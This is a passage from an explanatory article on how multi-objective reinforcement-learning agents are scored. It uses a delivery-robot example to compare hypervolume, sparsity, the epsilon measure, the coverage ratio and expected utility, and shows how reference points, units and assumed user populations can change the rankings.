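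From (−1, −1), B scores 42 and C scores 36.59. Suppose the speeds are in kilometres per hour and the evaluator converts them to metres per hour, which multiplies them by 1,000. If the evaluator also converts the reference point to (−1000, −1), the scores become 42,000 and 36,590. If the evaluator leaves it at (−1, −1), B scores 30,511.5 and C scores 30,596, so C now scores higher. With a reference point at (0, 0), this mistake has no effect and can go unnoticed, because zero times 1,000 is still zero.

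Stretching some parts of a scale more than others can change the ranking even when the evaluator treats the reference point correctly. If we replace every speed and care score by its square root and measure from (0, 0), B scores 5.48 and C scores 5.05. C was ahead before, and all dominance relations stay the same. The score therefore depends on whether an objective is recorded as, say, effort or the square of effort.

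### Which parts of the front add most volume

When a method can return only a limited number of policies, hypervolume favours placing them on some parts of the front over others. Researchers used to disagree about which parts. Zitzler and Thiele suspected that it favours stretches that bulge outwards, others saw a bias towards the ends of the front, and others reported an even spread. Auger, Bader and colleagues worked out the answer for two objectives in *Hypervolume-based Multiobjective Optimization*.

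Their argument starts with a small change to one policy. List the policies from slowest to fastest, and slide one of them along the front towards more speed. Its strip gets wider, which adds area, and also gets shorter, which removes area. In the best arrangement, the gain and the loss cancel out for every policy between the two ends:

yᵢ − yᵢ₊₁ = sᵢ (xᵢ − xᵢ₋₁).

Here xᵢ and yᵢ are the speed and care of policy i, and sᵢ is the steepness of the front there, meaning the care lost per point of speed gained. On a straight front the steepness is constant, so the policies are equally spaced. As the number of policies grows on a curved front, their density along it becomes proportional to

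√(s / (1 + s²)).

The density is highest when s = 1, where the front runs at 45 degrees and gaining one point of speed means losing one point of care. Where gaining a point of speed means losing ten points of care, or a tenth of a point, the density is about 45% of that maximum. Where it means losing 100 points, or a hundredth of a point, the density is about 14%. Only the slope matters, so the ends and outward bulges of the front don't get denser coverage because of their position or shape. The middle of a symmetrical dent also runs at 45 degrees, so hypervolume favours dense coverage there even though no user with a linear utility function would choose those policies.

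The set of policies that maximizes hypervolume can exclude the ends of the front. Auger and colleagues prove that if the care gained per unit of speed given up grows without limit near the fastest policy, the best set of any fixed size excludes that policy, wherever the reference point is. On fronts without such an end, a reference point slightly beyond the nadir is enough to include both extremes once the set is large enough, though they could not say in general how large that is. Their guarantee for sets of any size can require a much more distant point, such as two full ranges beyond the nadir on one objective in a common test problem.

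### Three or more objectives

The strip method extends to more objectives by cutting the volume into slices. Suppose the robot's owner also scores energy saved, and that A's fast, compromise and careful policies score 2, 4 and 1 on it. Measured from zero:

- Between energy scores of 2 and 4, only the compromise counts. Its rectangle has an area of 25, and the slice is 2 thick, which gives 50.
- Between 1 and 2, the fast policy joins it. The area is 30 and the slice gives 30.
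- Between 0 and 1, all three policies count. The area is 35 and the slice gives 35.

The hypervolume is 115. Each slice is a two-objective problem. With four objectives, each slice would be a three-objective problem with slices of its own. Guerreiro and colleagues note that each extra objective typically multiplies the running time of such methods by the number of solutions. For a set of 100 solutions, one more objective can mean about 100 times as much work.

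Better algorithms shorten the calculation, but *Approximating the least hypervolume contributor* (2008) cites a proof that computing hypervolume exactly is #P-hard in the number of objectives. This means no exact algorithm can run in time polynomial in the number of objectives and solutions unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. In the experiments of *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?* (2021), the running times of exact methods also grew exponentially with the number of objectives on ordinary test sets.

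The usual alternative is to estimate the hypervolume by drawing random points from a box that contains all the solutions and multiplying the share that the set dominates by the volume of the box. A dominates 35% of the square from (0, 0) to (10, 10), so 10,000 random points would give an estimate of about 35, with a standard error of about 0.5. That is easily precise enough to distinguish A from C, but not two methods whose scores differ by 1%. When the set dominates only a tiny part of the box, which can happen with many objectives, the evaluator needs far more points for the same relative accuracy.

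Most tests for reinforcement-learning agents have two to six objectives, so computing the exact hypervolume of the final solutions is usually practical. Computing time matters more when a training algorithm recomputes hypervolume at every step to decide which solutions to keep.

### Weighting the volume

Ordinary hypervolume counts every unit of volume equally. In 2007 Zitzler, Dimo Brockhoff and Thiele proposed letting some regions count for more, so that the score could reflect what a user wants. The evaluator chooses a weight function w(z), which is positive everywhere, and adds up the weights over the dominated region D instead of measuring its plain volume:

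H_w(S, r) = ∫ w(z) dz, taken over all z in D.

When w is 1 everywhere, this is ordinary hypervolume. Because every region keeps some positive weight, the dominance guarantee survives.

Suppose the robot's owner mainly wants fast deliveries, so the evaluator triples the weight of the region with speeds above 5. Measured from (0, 0), A then scores 45, B scores 31 and C scores 26.47, so B moves ahead of C. For an owner who judges a delivery by min(speed, care), the evaluator could instead put nearly all the weight on the diagonal, where speed and care are equal. The score then depends almost entirely on how far up the diagonal the set reaches, which is 5 for A and C and 1 for B. These are the values this owner would get from the best policy in each set.

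Few users could write down a weight function, so researchers later looked for easier ways to state a preference. In *Investigating and Exploiting the Bias of the Weighted Hypervolume*, Auger, Bader and colleagues (2009) let the user say how densely solutions should cover each part of an imagined front, then derive the weights from that. The density is proportional to the square root of the weight, so doubling the density in one region relative to the others requires four times the weight there.

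The 2007 proposal was also hard to use with more than two objectives. In *Articulating User Preferences in Many-Objective Problems by Sampling the Weighted Hypervolume*, Auger, Bader and colleagues (2009) offer two kinds of weights that work for any number of objectives. One stresses a single objective, and the other follows a bell curve that peaks at a return vector the user would like. They estimate the score by drawing more random points where the weight is higher, so the accuracy doesn't depend on the weights. They tested this with up to 25 objectives.

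Both studies used the weights to steer a search on mathematical test problems, where a rough idea of what the user wants is enough. Comparing finished agents requires more accurate weights, because changing the weight function can reverse the result, just as changing the reference point can. Evaluators need evidence about users to justify the weights, and if that evidence is good enough, they could use it to estimate those users' utility directly.

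## Measuring gaps and distance to the front: sparsity, the epsilon measure and the coverage ratio

Evaluators who lack that evidence often add a second score that also doesn't involve users. Some scores measure the gaps between solutions, since an owner who can choose a speed of 5 or 10 might have wanted 7. Others compare the set with the best known front.

### Sparsity

Xu, Tian and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction-Guided Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Robot Control*, wanted a dense set of policies, and they introduced sparsity to measure how far a set falls short of that. The evaluator sorts the solutions' values on each objective separately, squares the gaps between neighbouring values, adds up the squares over all objectives and divides by the number of solutions minus one:

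S(P) = 1/(|P| − 1) × Σⱼ Σᵢ (Pⱼ(i) − Pⱼ(i+1))².

Here |P| is the number of solutions and Pⱼ(i) is the i-th value in the sorted list for objective j. Lower scores are better.

The three policies in the delivery robot's set A have speeds of 10, 5 and 1. The gaps between them are 5 and 4, and the squares of these gaps add up to 41. The care scores are the same three numbers, so the total for both objectives is 82, and dividing by 2 gives a sparsity of 41. Set B has one gap of 9.5 on each objective, which gives a sparsity of 180.5. Set C has one gap of 0.1 on each, which gives 0.02. Lower sparsity is better, so set C scores best by far, even though its two policies are nearly the same.

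With two objectives and no dominated solutions, sorting by speed gives the reverse of sorting by care, so sparsity is the average squared distance between neighbours on the front. With three objectives, neighbours on one objective may not be neighbours on another, so the formula can add up gaps between different pairs of policies. In the earlier example, A's fast, compromise and careful policies scored 2, 4 and 1 on energy, which puts the fast policy next to the careful one, although the two are at opposite ends on speed.

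### Better sets with worse scores

Suppose C's designers add B's fast policy, (10.5, 1). C still has both compromises, so no user is worse off, and an owner in a hurry is much better off. Yet sparsity rises from 0.02 to about 22.2, because the new policy is far from the old ones.

The same thing happens with trained robots. In *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues (2026) compared their method with several others on a simulated ant with two objectives. Their method reached a hypervolume of 288,000, against 59,000 for C-MORL, but its sparsity was worse, at 750 against 130. They attribute this to the wider front, and treat hypervolume and expected utility as their main scores.

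Adding a nearly useless policy can improve the sparsity score. If B's designers add (10.4, 1.1), a near-copy of their fast policy, sparsity falls from 180.5 to 88.4. The wide gap in the middle remains, but the formula now averages it with a tiny one. De las Heras Molins and colleagues warn that sparsity can mislead when sets differ in size.

If N solutions are evenly spaced and cover a range of L on each of two objectives, sparsity is

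2L² / (N − 1)².

A method can therefore divide its sparsity by four either by doubling the number of gaps or by covering only half of the front with the same number of gaps. A set of 101 policies spread evenly between B's two extremes would score 0.018, almost the same as C's 0.02.

### Sets with a single policy

If C's designers found a policy worth (6, 6), it would dominate both compromises and leave only one solution in the set. Every user would be better off, but the set would no longer have a sparsity score because the formula would divide zero by zero.

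Researchers report sparsity differently when a method finds only one policy. Adikari and colleagues leave the entry blank for a method that did so on three of their four tasks. In Ambadkar and colleagues' results for a simulated humanoid, three rival methods have a sparsity of 0.00, which they interpret as collapse to a single policy. But scores in that row are in units of 10,000, so 0.00 could mean any value below 50, and their own method's score of 30 would also round to 0.00. Their plots, where some rivals reach only one or two trade-offs, are better evidence of collapse. An evaluator should state the number of undominated solutions next to every sparsity score.

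### Units and formulas

Hypervolume rankings stay the same when the units change, as long as the reference point is converted too. Sparsity rankings can change, because the formula adds squared gaps on one objective to squared gaps on another. In A, for example, the fast policy and the compromise have a sparsity of 41, and so do the compromise and the careful policy. If the evaluator multiplies all speeds by 10, the sparsity rises to 2,516 for the first pair and 1,625 for the second. Multiplying the care scores by 10 instead reverses the order. Normalising the objectives, with the same bounds for every set, stops the choice of units from affecting the ranking.

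Readers also need to check which formula a paper uses. Both de las Heras Molins and colleagues and Adikari and colleagues describe sparsity in words as an average distance, but print a formula that squares the gaps, which is a different measure. The plain average distance between neighbours is the length of the path through all the solutions divided by the number of gaps, so it hardly depends on where the intermediate solutions lie. For C with the fast policy added, it is 3.40. Moving the middle policy from (5.1, 4.9) to (7.75, 3), halfway between the other two, makes the spacing even. The plain average stays at 3.40, but the squared version falls from 22.2 to 11.6.

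### Spread and resolution

In their guide, Hayes and colleagues recommend two properties that are easy to confuse. They argue that, of two sets with equal hypervolume, the one whose solutions are farther apart is better because it gives users more variety. They also say that solutions should cover the front densely, and offer sparsity as the measure for this.

A set of policies has a spread, which is how much of the front it covers, and a resolution, which is how finely a user can adjust the trade-off within that range. With a fixed number of policies, more spread means less resolution. Sparsity measures only resolution, so it gets worse as spread increases. Reading low sparsity as a sign of diversity is therefore misleading. *Reward Dimension Reduction for Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this when it says that low sparsity ensures a diverse range of trade-offs.

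The guide's worked example, on controlling a dam, shows why spread matters. One method trained 30 policies separately, each for a user with a different linear utility function. Most ended up close to a single trade-off between flooding and water supply. Another method rewarded policies during training for being far from their neighbours, and produced a much wider range of trade-offs. The small gaps within the first method's cluster would improve its sparsity score.

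### Reading sparsity beside hypervolume

The usual answer to these problems is to read sparsity together with hypervolume. Xu and colleagues want high hypervolume as well as low sparsity, and Adikari and colleagues say that a collapsed front can look good unless hypervolume is reported too. In one of Xu and colleagues' experiments, on a simulated walking robot, a baseline that chose at random which policy to train next and for which weights had a sparsity of 700, against 12,800 for an established method called MOEA/D. But its hypervolume was also lower, at 4.11 million against 4.44 million, so sparsity alone would have made the random method look better than it was.

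When hypervolume and sparsity disagree, there is no rule for trading one against the other. Adikari and colleagues compared their method with a rival, PbMORL, on a task where a robot arm closes a drawer. PbMORL had the higher average hypervolume but the worse average sparsity, 3,814 against 429. The standard deviation of PbMORL's sparsity across training seeds was 3,619, so even that large difference is weak evidence. Each method trained only six policies, so one wide gap can determine the sparsity score.

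Even when hypervolume and sparsity agree, they can favor a set that is worse for every user with a linear utility function. With (0, 0) as the reference point, C beats B on hypervolume, 25.49 to 20. C also beats B on sparsity, where lower is better, 0.02 to 180.5. Yet B gives each of these users at least 5.75, while C never gives them more than 5.1.

Xu and colleagues report something similar for the walking robot. Their method beat MOEA/D on both scores, with a hypervolume of 4.82 million and a sparsity of 400, but it missed the high-speed end of the front that MOEA/D reached. An owner who mainly wanted speed would have done better with MOEA/D. The comparison also favoured their method because it selected what to train next by predicting the effect on hypervolume and sparsity, the same two scores used to judge the results.

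### The epsilon measure

The epsilon measure compares a solution set with a reference set, ideally the true front. For each reference vector, the evaluator finds the solution that comes closest to matching it on every objective, and notes that solution's largest shortfall. The score is the worst of these shortfalls:

ε(S, R) = max over v in R of [ min over v′ in S of [ maxᵢ (vᵢ − v′ᵢ) ] ].

Lower is better. Hayes and colleagues call this the additive version.

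The true front of the robot example is unknown, so we can pool A, B and C and remove the dominated vectors. This leaves (10.5, 1), (5.1, 4.9), (5, 5) and (1, 10.5). A's fast policy is 0.5 short of (10.5, 1) in speed, its careful policy is 0.5 short of (1, 10.5) in care, and its compromise is at most 0.1 short of the other two, so A scores 0.5. B has both extremes, but each is 4 points short of (5, 5) in either speed or care, so B scores 4. C has the best sparsity but the worst score here, 5.5, because its most careful policy has a care score of only 5, compared with 10.5 on the pooled front.

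With a fixed reference set, adding a policy can never make this score worse, but it may leave it unchanged. Giving C the fast policy leaves its score at 5.5 because the careful policy is still missing.

A's epsilon score of 0.5 means that for every trade-off in the reference set, A has a policy at most half a point worse on each objective. A user with linear utility, whose weights add up to 1, therefore loses at most 0.5 in utility by choosing from A instead of the reference set. Hayes and colleagues prefer the epsilon measure to hypervolume for this reason, and note that it limits the utility loss for any utility function that doesn't change too steeply.

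That limit can be far above the real loss. B scores 4 because it lacks the compromise, but no linear user wants the compromise, so linear users lose nothing with B.

Hayes and colleagues also give a multiplicative version, in which ε is the largest shortfall as a fraction of the solution's own value: vᵢ ≤ v′ᵢ(1 + ε). The choice of version and units changes the ranking:

| Version | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
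| Additive, speed in kilometres per hour | 0.5 | 4 | 5.5 |
| Additive, speed in metres per hour | 500 | 4 | 5,400 |
| Multiplicative | 0.05 | 4 | 1.1 |

When speed is measured in metres per hour, A's small shortfall in speed outweighs any difference in care, so B ranks first. The multiplicative version doesn't depend on units, but it needs positive returns. Many tasks have negative returns, such as the time penalty in Deep Sea Treasure, and multiplying these by 1 + ε makes them worse instead of better.

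Because the score is a worst case, a single overestimate in the reference set can determine it. If noise put a policy at (13, 1) in that set, A's additive score would rise from 0.5 to 3. The evaluator should check the reference vectors with new episodes and report which one determined each set's score.

The epsilon measure can also compare two sets directly, with one as the reference. If ε(X, Y) is zero or less, then for every policy in Y, X has one that is at least as good on every objective. For A and B, the score is 0.5 in one direction and 4 in the other, so neither set can fully replace the other.

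### The coverage ratio

The coverage ratio counts how many of the right solutions a method found. Hayes and colleagues take it from a 2019 paper by Runzhe Yang, Xingyuan Sun and Karthik Narasimhan. It needs a finite list of correct return vectors, called the coverage set. A solution v matches a correct vector v* if the differences between them, added up over all objectives, are less than a chosen fraction of the size of v*:

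Σᵢ |vᵢ − v*ᵢ| / Σᵢ |v*ᵢ| < tolerance.

Precision is the number of matching solutions divided by the number of solutions in the set. Recall is the same number divided by the number of correct vectors. The coverage ratio combines them:

CR = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose the four pooled vectors are the correct ones and the tolerance is 5%. All three of A's policies match, so its precision is 1, its recall is 3/4 and its coverage ratio is 0.86. B and C each have two policies, both of which match, so each has a coverage ratio of 0.67.

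Hayes and colleagues object that the tolerance is arbitrary and can decide the ranking, which happens here. A's extremes are about 4.3% away from B's, so with a tolerance of 1% only A's compromise still matches. A's score drops to 0.29, while B and C stay at 0.67.

They also object that several solutions can match the same correct vector. If C's designers add two more near-copies of the compromise, such as (5.05, 4.95) and (4.95, 5.05), C has four matches at a tolerance of 5%. Precision and recall are then both 1, so C gets a perfect score even though it has no fast or careful policy. A fifth near-copy would raise recall to 1.25. Counting each correct vector at most once when calculating recall would prevent this.

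Another objection is that the score weights precision and recall equally, although missing policies can harm users more than extra ones. For linear users, the correct list would contain only (10.5, 1) and (1, 10.5), and B would score 1. Adding a policy at (5.75, 5.75), the average of the two, would lower the score to 0.8 without harming any user, while removing one of the extremes would harm users. Finally, the score gives every match the same credit, regardless of how much users gain from it, and doesn't measure how widely the matches are spread.

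### Where each measure is useful

Sparsity is informative when two sets have the same number of solutions, reach the same extremes and are about equally good in between. The more evenly spaced set then has the lower score. In other cases, the evaluator can measure spread and resolution separately by reporting the best value reached on each objective and the widest gap between neighbours.

The additive epsilon measure suits an evaluator who wants to limit how badly any user could be served. It requires the objectives to be scaled so that losing one point matters about equally on each, and a reference set the evaluator has reason to trust.

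The coverage ratio is best kept for small problems with a known, finite list of correct answers, where it can show whether an algorithm works as intended. In the original Deep Sea Treasure, a method that relies on linear weights can find only the nearest and farthest of the ten treasures. Its coverage ratio of 0.33 shows that it missed most of the Pareto front, even though no user with linear preferences would have wanted the other eight treasures.

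## Estimating what users would gain: expected utility and maximum utility loss

Hypervolume, sparsity and the other scores so far describe a solution set without accounting for what a user would choose from it. In *Quality Assessment of MORL Algorithms*, Zintgraf, Kanters and colleagues (2015) argued that evaluators of multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL) should start from the user. At the time, researchers were comparing algorithms on a few limited benchmarks, with scores that didn't directly measure what a user gains. Zintgraf and colleagues proposed two scores that do, expected utility and maximum utility loss. *PRISM* (2026), which introduces a new training method, also reports expected utility because hypervolume has no direct link to utility.

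### The two measures

To compute the expected utility metric (EUM), the evaluator imagines a population of users, lets each one pick their favourite policy from the set, and averages the utilities they get:

EUM(S) = average over users u of [ max over v in S of u(v) ].

Suppose all the delivery robot's potential owners are linear users, and the weight w they put on speed is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. With set A, owners with w above one half take the fast policy, which is worth 1 + 9w to them. Their average w is 0.75, so they get 7.75 on average. The other half take the careful policy and, by symmetry, also average 7.75, so A scores 7.75. The same calculation gives B a score of 1 + 9.5 × 0.75 = 8.125. With C, half of the owners take (5, 5) and get 5, while the rest take (5.1, 4.9) and get 5.05 on average, so C scores 5.025. A's compromise policy adds nothing to its score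 because nobody picks it. B scores highest, although it had the lowest hypervolume when measured from (0, 0).

Maximum utility loss (MUL) concerns the worst-served user. It compares the set S with a reference set R:

MUL(S, R) = max over users u of [ max over v in R of u(v) − max over v in S of u(v) ].

Ideally, R contains the best possible policy for every user. Since that set is usually unknown, Hayes and colleagues suggest using the union of the sets produced by the compared methods. In the union of A, B and C, every linear user's favourite is one of B's two policies, so B has a loss of 0. A's worst-served owner values only speed and gets 10 instead of 10.5, a loss of 0.5. C's worst-served owner values only care and gets 5 instead of 10.5, a loss of 5.5.

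B's maximum utility loss of zero is a stronger result than its higher EUM, because no linear user would do better with A or C. B's EUM is therefore at least as high as theirs for any mix of linear users.

The result depends on the class of users. If the evaluator adds an owner with utility min(speed, care), who gets 5 from A's compromise and 1 from anything in B, B's maximum loss rises from 0 to 4. The three sets' maximum losses are then 0.5, 4 and 5.5, the same as their epsilon scores. The scores match because the epsilon measure is also a maximum utility loss. Its class of users has one user for each reference vector, who takes that vector as a target and judges a policy by its largest shortfall from it.

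*Pareto Conditioned Networks* (2022) points out that a worst case doesn't show the typical loss, so it also averages the shortfalls over the reference vectors. This gives 0.275 for A, 1.975 for B and 2.725 for C. The researchers meant this average as an approximate upper limit on the expected loss, but it can be too low. The uniform linear owners lose 0.375 on average by choosing from A instead of the union, which is more than A's average shortfall of 0.275. The reference set includes two compromises that none of these owners wants, and they lower A's average shortfall.

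### The assumed users decide the result

Hayes and colleagues warn that EUM is meaningful only with a good prior over utility functions, that is, a realistic assumption about how common each kind of user is. In practice, researchers rarely look for one. They usually use a weighted sum with uniformly distributed weights, according to *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023), which also notes that EUM resembles an older family of scores called R-metrics. MORL-Baselines' *Performance indicators* explains that the library's functions for EUM and maximum utility loss take a list of weights from the evaluator and apply a weighted sum by default, though the evaluator can supply another utility function.

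A method that offers only B's fast policy, (10.5, 1), scores 5.75 when owners have linear utilities and their weights on speed are spread evenly between 0 and 1. That beats C, which scores 5.025. If the robot's owners all deliver glassware and their weights on speed are spread evenly between 0 and 0.4, the fast policy's score falls to 2.9, while C scores 5.

A less drastic change keeps every linear user but alters how common each one is. Huang and colleagues draw 50 weightings from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 0.5, which makes lopsided preferences more common. With two objectives, about 41% of such users put less than a tenth of their weight on one objective, compared with 20% of uniform users. The robot's scores become 8.36 for A, 8.77 for B and 5.03 for C, so the order stays the same.

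Replacing linear owners with non-linear ones matters more here. If every owner has the utility min(speed, care), A and C score 5 and B scores 1. In a mixed population of uniform linear owners and min owners, A overtakes B once min owners make up about 8.6% of the population.

That calculation treats a point of utility as equally important for every owner, an assumption nobody can check by watching what owners choose. Suppose two owners get utilities of 5 and 5 from one set, and 1 and 8 from another. The first set has the higher average, 5 to 4.5. Squaring all the utilities leaves both owners' choices unchanged but puts the second set ahead, 32.5 to 25. For users with linear utilities, making each user's weights add up to 1 sets a common scale by convention.

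Hayes and colleagues note that if a user's utility can be measured after deployment, as revenue can, evaluators can compare solution sets on it directly. In Roijers and colleagues' mining example, the weights are the day's mineral prices, so the mine's owner could use several years of past prices as the population of weights. Most robots have no such record, so an evaluator can only try several populations and report whether the ranking stays the same.

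### Units and the zero point

Even "uniform" describes different users in different units. Suppose the evaluator records the robot's speed in tenths of a kilometre per hour instead of kilometres per hour. A's fast policy becomes (100, 1) and its careful policy becomes (10, 10). A linear owner now values them at

- 1 + 99w for the fast policy,
- 10 for the careful one.

The fast policy wins whenever w is above 1/11, so the share of "uniform" owners who choose it rises from 50% to about 91%. The robot is the same, but the evaluator has changed the preferences it assumes owners have. Equal weights now treat one kilometre per hour as worth ten points of care instead of one.

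Changing the unit of speed can reverse a ranking. In kilometres per hour, a method that offers only A's fast policy scores 5.5 and one that offers only B's careful policy scores 5.75. In the smaller unit, the first method scores 50.5 and the second scores 10.25.

Benchmark designers make such choices whenever they write a reward. In one widely used test, a hopping robot's objectives are forward speed and jumping height. *Efficient Discovery of Pareto Front for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a version in which the reward for height is the robot's height above its starting position multiplied by 10. Without that factor of 10, the same uniform population would care a tenth as much about jumping relative to speed.

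*Preference-Conditioned Group-Relative Policy Optimization for Terminally Constrained Multi-Objective Control* (2026) proves a related result about training algorithms that divide each objective's learning signal by its own spread before applying the user's weights. If the spreads all differ, then unless the user cares about only one objective, the agent trains for different weights from the ones the user chose, even if those were equal.

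Huang and colleagues normalise each objective to run from 0 to 1 before applying the weights, so the choice of units no longer affects what the weights mean. Equal weights then mean that going from worst to best on speed is worth as much as going from worst to best on care. That is easier to explain to an owner, but it isn't evidence that owners value the two changes equally. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (2026) normalises rewards during training but computes its scores from the raw returns, so equal weights can mean different things in training and scoring.

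The zero point of each objective causes a smaller problem. If the evaluator adds 100 to every speed and care score, every linear user's utility rises by 100, because the weights add up to 1. B still leads A by 0.375, but its lead shrinks from 4.8% to 0.35%. Such constants are common. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests, agents control the heating of a building with 23 zones, and each of the three objectives includes a bonus of 23 points at every step. Readers will therefore find it hard to interpret a claim that one method has 9% higher expected utility than another, like the one in Liu and colleagues' introduction, unless they know where zero is.

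One remedy is to fix both ends of the scale. *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) normalises scores so that a policy that acts at random gets 0 and an expert trained on a single objective gets 100.

### Averaging over a grid of weights

With two objectives and a handful of policies, an evaluator can work out EUM exactly, as above. With more, the usual method is to average over a list of weightings, often a regular grid. A grid with step 1/k and n objectives contains every weighting whose entries are multiples of 1/k, and the number of these is

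(k + n − 1)! / (k! (n − 1)!).

A coarse grid gives biased scores because too many of its users have extreme weightings. A's exact score is 7.75. A grid of 101 weightings gives 7.77, a grid of 20 gives 7.87, and a grid of three (all speed, half and half, all care) gives 8.5. The three-weighting grid's error of 0.75 is twice the difference between A and B.

Fine grids become very large as the number of objectives grows. With nine objectives, a step of 0.1 means 43,758 weightings and a step of 0.01 means about 350 billion. Liu and colleagues, whose training method is called C-MORL, made the step larger for tests with more objectives:

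| Objectives | Step | Number of weightings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 101 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 66 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 286 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 21 |
| 9 | 0.5 | 45 |

With a step of 0.5, each of the 21 or 45 imaginary users either puts all their weight on one objective or splits it equally between two. The nine-objective test is another version of the heated building, with separate scores for temperature, energy cost and swings in power use on each of three floors. The 45 users therefore don't include a manager who wants comfortable temperatures on every floor or one who wants to cut the energy bill for the whole building.

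This kind of grid favours specialised policies. Suppose one method offers nine policies, each scoring 10 on one objective and 0 on the other eight, while another offers a single policy that scores 4 on all nine. A user gets 10 times their largest weight from the first method and 4 from the second. In the grid of 45, the largest weight averages 0.6, so the first method wins by 6 to 4. Among users spread uniformly over all possible weightings, the largest weight averages only about 0.31, so the first method scores about 3.1 and loses to the second.

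It is unclear whether the coarse grid affected Liu and colleagues' ranking. On the nine-objective building, C-MORL scored 3,500 and the next-best method scored 3,460, a difference small enough that a different population might reverse their order.

Some later papers use much larger samples. *Reward Dimension Reduction for Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* averages over 126 weightings for a lunar lander and 15,504 for a traffic task. *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* draws 500 random weightings for tests with up to five objectives. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* still uses regular grids on tasks with two to six objectives.

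Later papers may also include results from the 45-user grid by copying earlier scores. In 2026, Ambadkar and colleagues reported expected utility on the nine-objective building. Their three scores for a rival method, CAPQL, match Liu and colleagues' to the last digit, including the margins of error, so they probably come from the earlier evaluation. If Ambadkar and colleagues used a finer grid for their own method, its expected utility and CAPQL's were calculated over different sets of users.

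Random sampling suits problems with many objectives because it does not require filling a grid. Its standard error depends on the number of users sampled and how much their utilities vary. With 500 owners sampled uniformly, the standard error of A's score is about 0.06. Comparisons are far more precise if every method is scored on the same 500 owners. The standard error of the difference between A and B is then about 0.003, because an owner with strong preferences gets a high score from both sets. To sample weightings uniformly, the evaluator can draw an independent exponential random number for each objective and divide each by their sum. Using uniform random numbers instead would produce too many users with balanced preferences.

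For a set of policies with known return vectors, evaluating even 43,758 weightings takes little time, because the evaluator only has to multiply and compare. Testing a preference-conditioned agent takes longer if the evaluator runs it again for each weighting. Liu and colleagues test such agents this way and average the utility the agent achieves when given each user's weights. This average is the realised expected utility, though several papers use "expected utility" or "EUM" both for it and for the value calculated from known return vectors.

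The weightings used in training also affect EUM. *Reward Dimension Reduction for Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* notes that its baseline trains on evenly spaced weightings of the original objectives, which naturally leads to a high EUM. A method has an advantage if it trains for the same users that the evaluator assumes.

### Average returns and single runs

Everything so far in this section gives each policy one return vector, its average over many runs. For linear users that is enough. For others, the evaluator has to decide whether to apply the utility function before or after averaging. If G is the return vector of one run of policy π, the two versions of EUM are

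- average over u of [ max over π of u(E[G]) ], for users who care about long-run averages,
- average over u of [ max over π of E[u(G)] ], for users who care about each run.

The robot that tosses a coin between the fast and the careful policy is worth 5.5 to the depot manager but only 1 to the customer with a single parcel, although both have the utility min(speed, care). If users are split evenly between managers and customers, the robot scores 3.25, compared with 5 for a robot that delivers (5, 5) every time.

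*Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues, 2021) uses a power plant to show when each version is right. If the law caps the plant's emissions over a whole year, low-emission days can offset high-emission ones, and only the average matters. If the plant pays a fine for every day above a limit, each day counts separately. For example, a plant that alternates between 5 and 15 tonnes a day meets a yearly cap that averages 10 tonnes a day, but it pays a fine every other day if the daily limit is 10 tonnes.

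The answer depends on whether the same person experiences enough runs for good and bad ones to balance out, not on the total number of runs. A hospital may use the same treatment policy thousands of times, but each patient cares about their own outcome and not the average, as Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2025) note in *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments*.

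The same user can choose differently under the two criteria. *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* gives an example with two lotteries and the utility function u = x₁² + x₂². The first lottery yields (4, 3) or (2, 3) with equal probability. The second yields (1, 3) with probability 0.9 and (10, 2) with probability 0.1.

| | Utility of the average | Average utility of single runs |
|---|---|---|
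| First lottery | 18 | 19 |
| Second lottery | 12.02 | 19.4 |

The second lottery's rare payout of 10 adds little to its average, but the square of that payout is 100, which is enough to put the lottery ahead when the user's utility depends on the result of each single run.

To evaluate agents for such users, the evaluator therefore has to keep the result of every run, not just the average return vectors. Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues base their solution sets on the whole distribution of returns. They start from first-order stochastic dominance, which ranks one policy above another if, for every threshold, its return is at least as likely to exceed that threshold.

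Reporting the spread of each objective doesn't show whether speed and care are high on the same run, which matters to a customer with min utility. *PRISM*, for example, adds a score for how well a set of policies trades high average returns against low standard deviations. But the coin-tossing robot has the same average and standard deviation on each objective as a robot that delivers (10, 10) half the time and (1, 1) the other half. The customer with min utility gets 1 from the coin-tossing robot and an average of 5.5 from the other.

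Too few test episodes can also produce an estimate that matches neither criterion. Suppose a policy's speed and care vary independently around 5, each following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. The manager's true utility is 5, and the customer's average utility is about 3.87. An evaluator who averages speed and care over 5 episodes and then takes the smaller average gets about 4.5 on average, which is wrong for both. With 100 episodes the result is about 4.89, close to the manager's value. For the customer, the evaluator should apply the utility function to each episode and then average the results, which avoids this bias with any number of episodes.

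### Learning for these users when outcomes are random

Agents can also have trouble learning what such users want, because the right choice on one day can depend on what the agent does on other days. Suppose the delivery robot sees each morning whether it is raining, which happens on half of all days, and then chooses the fast policy, the careful policy or the compromise. The manager takes the minimum of the long-run averages, so the best plan is to drive fast on dry days and carefully on wet ones, which averages (5.5, 5.5) and gives the manager 5.5. An agent that judges each day separately scores driving fast as min(10, 1) = 1, so it chooses the compromise every day and the manager gets 5.

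Ding and colleagues studied this problem in methods that, like Q-learning, choose the action with the best estimated value in the current situation. They ran each method 20 times on Space Traders, a small test where actions have random results, and counted how often it ended with the best policy for a user who cares about averages. They tried redesigning the rewards, giving the agent statistics about other runs, and letting it commit to several steps at once, but found that each approach had limitations. An earlier algorithm, K-learning, usually finds the best policy on such tests by using the whole history of the run, but its memory use grows exponentially with the number of situations.

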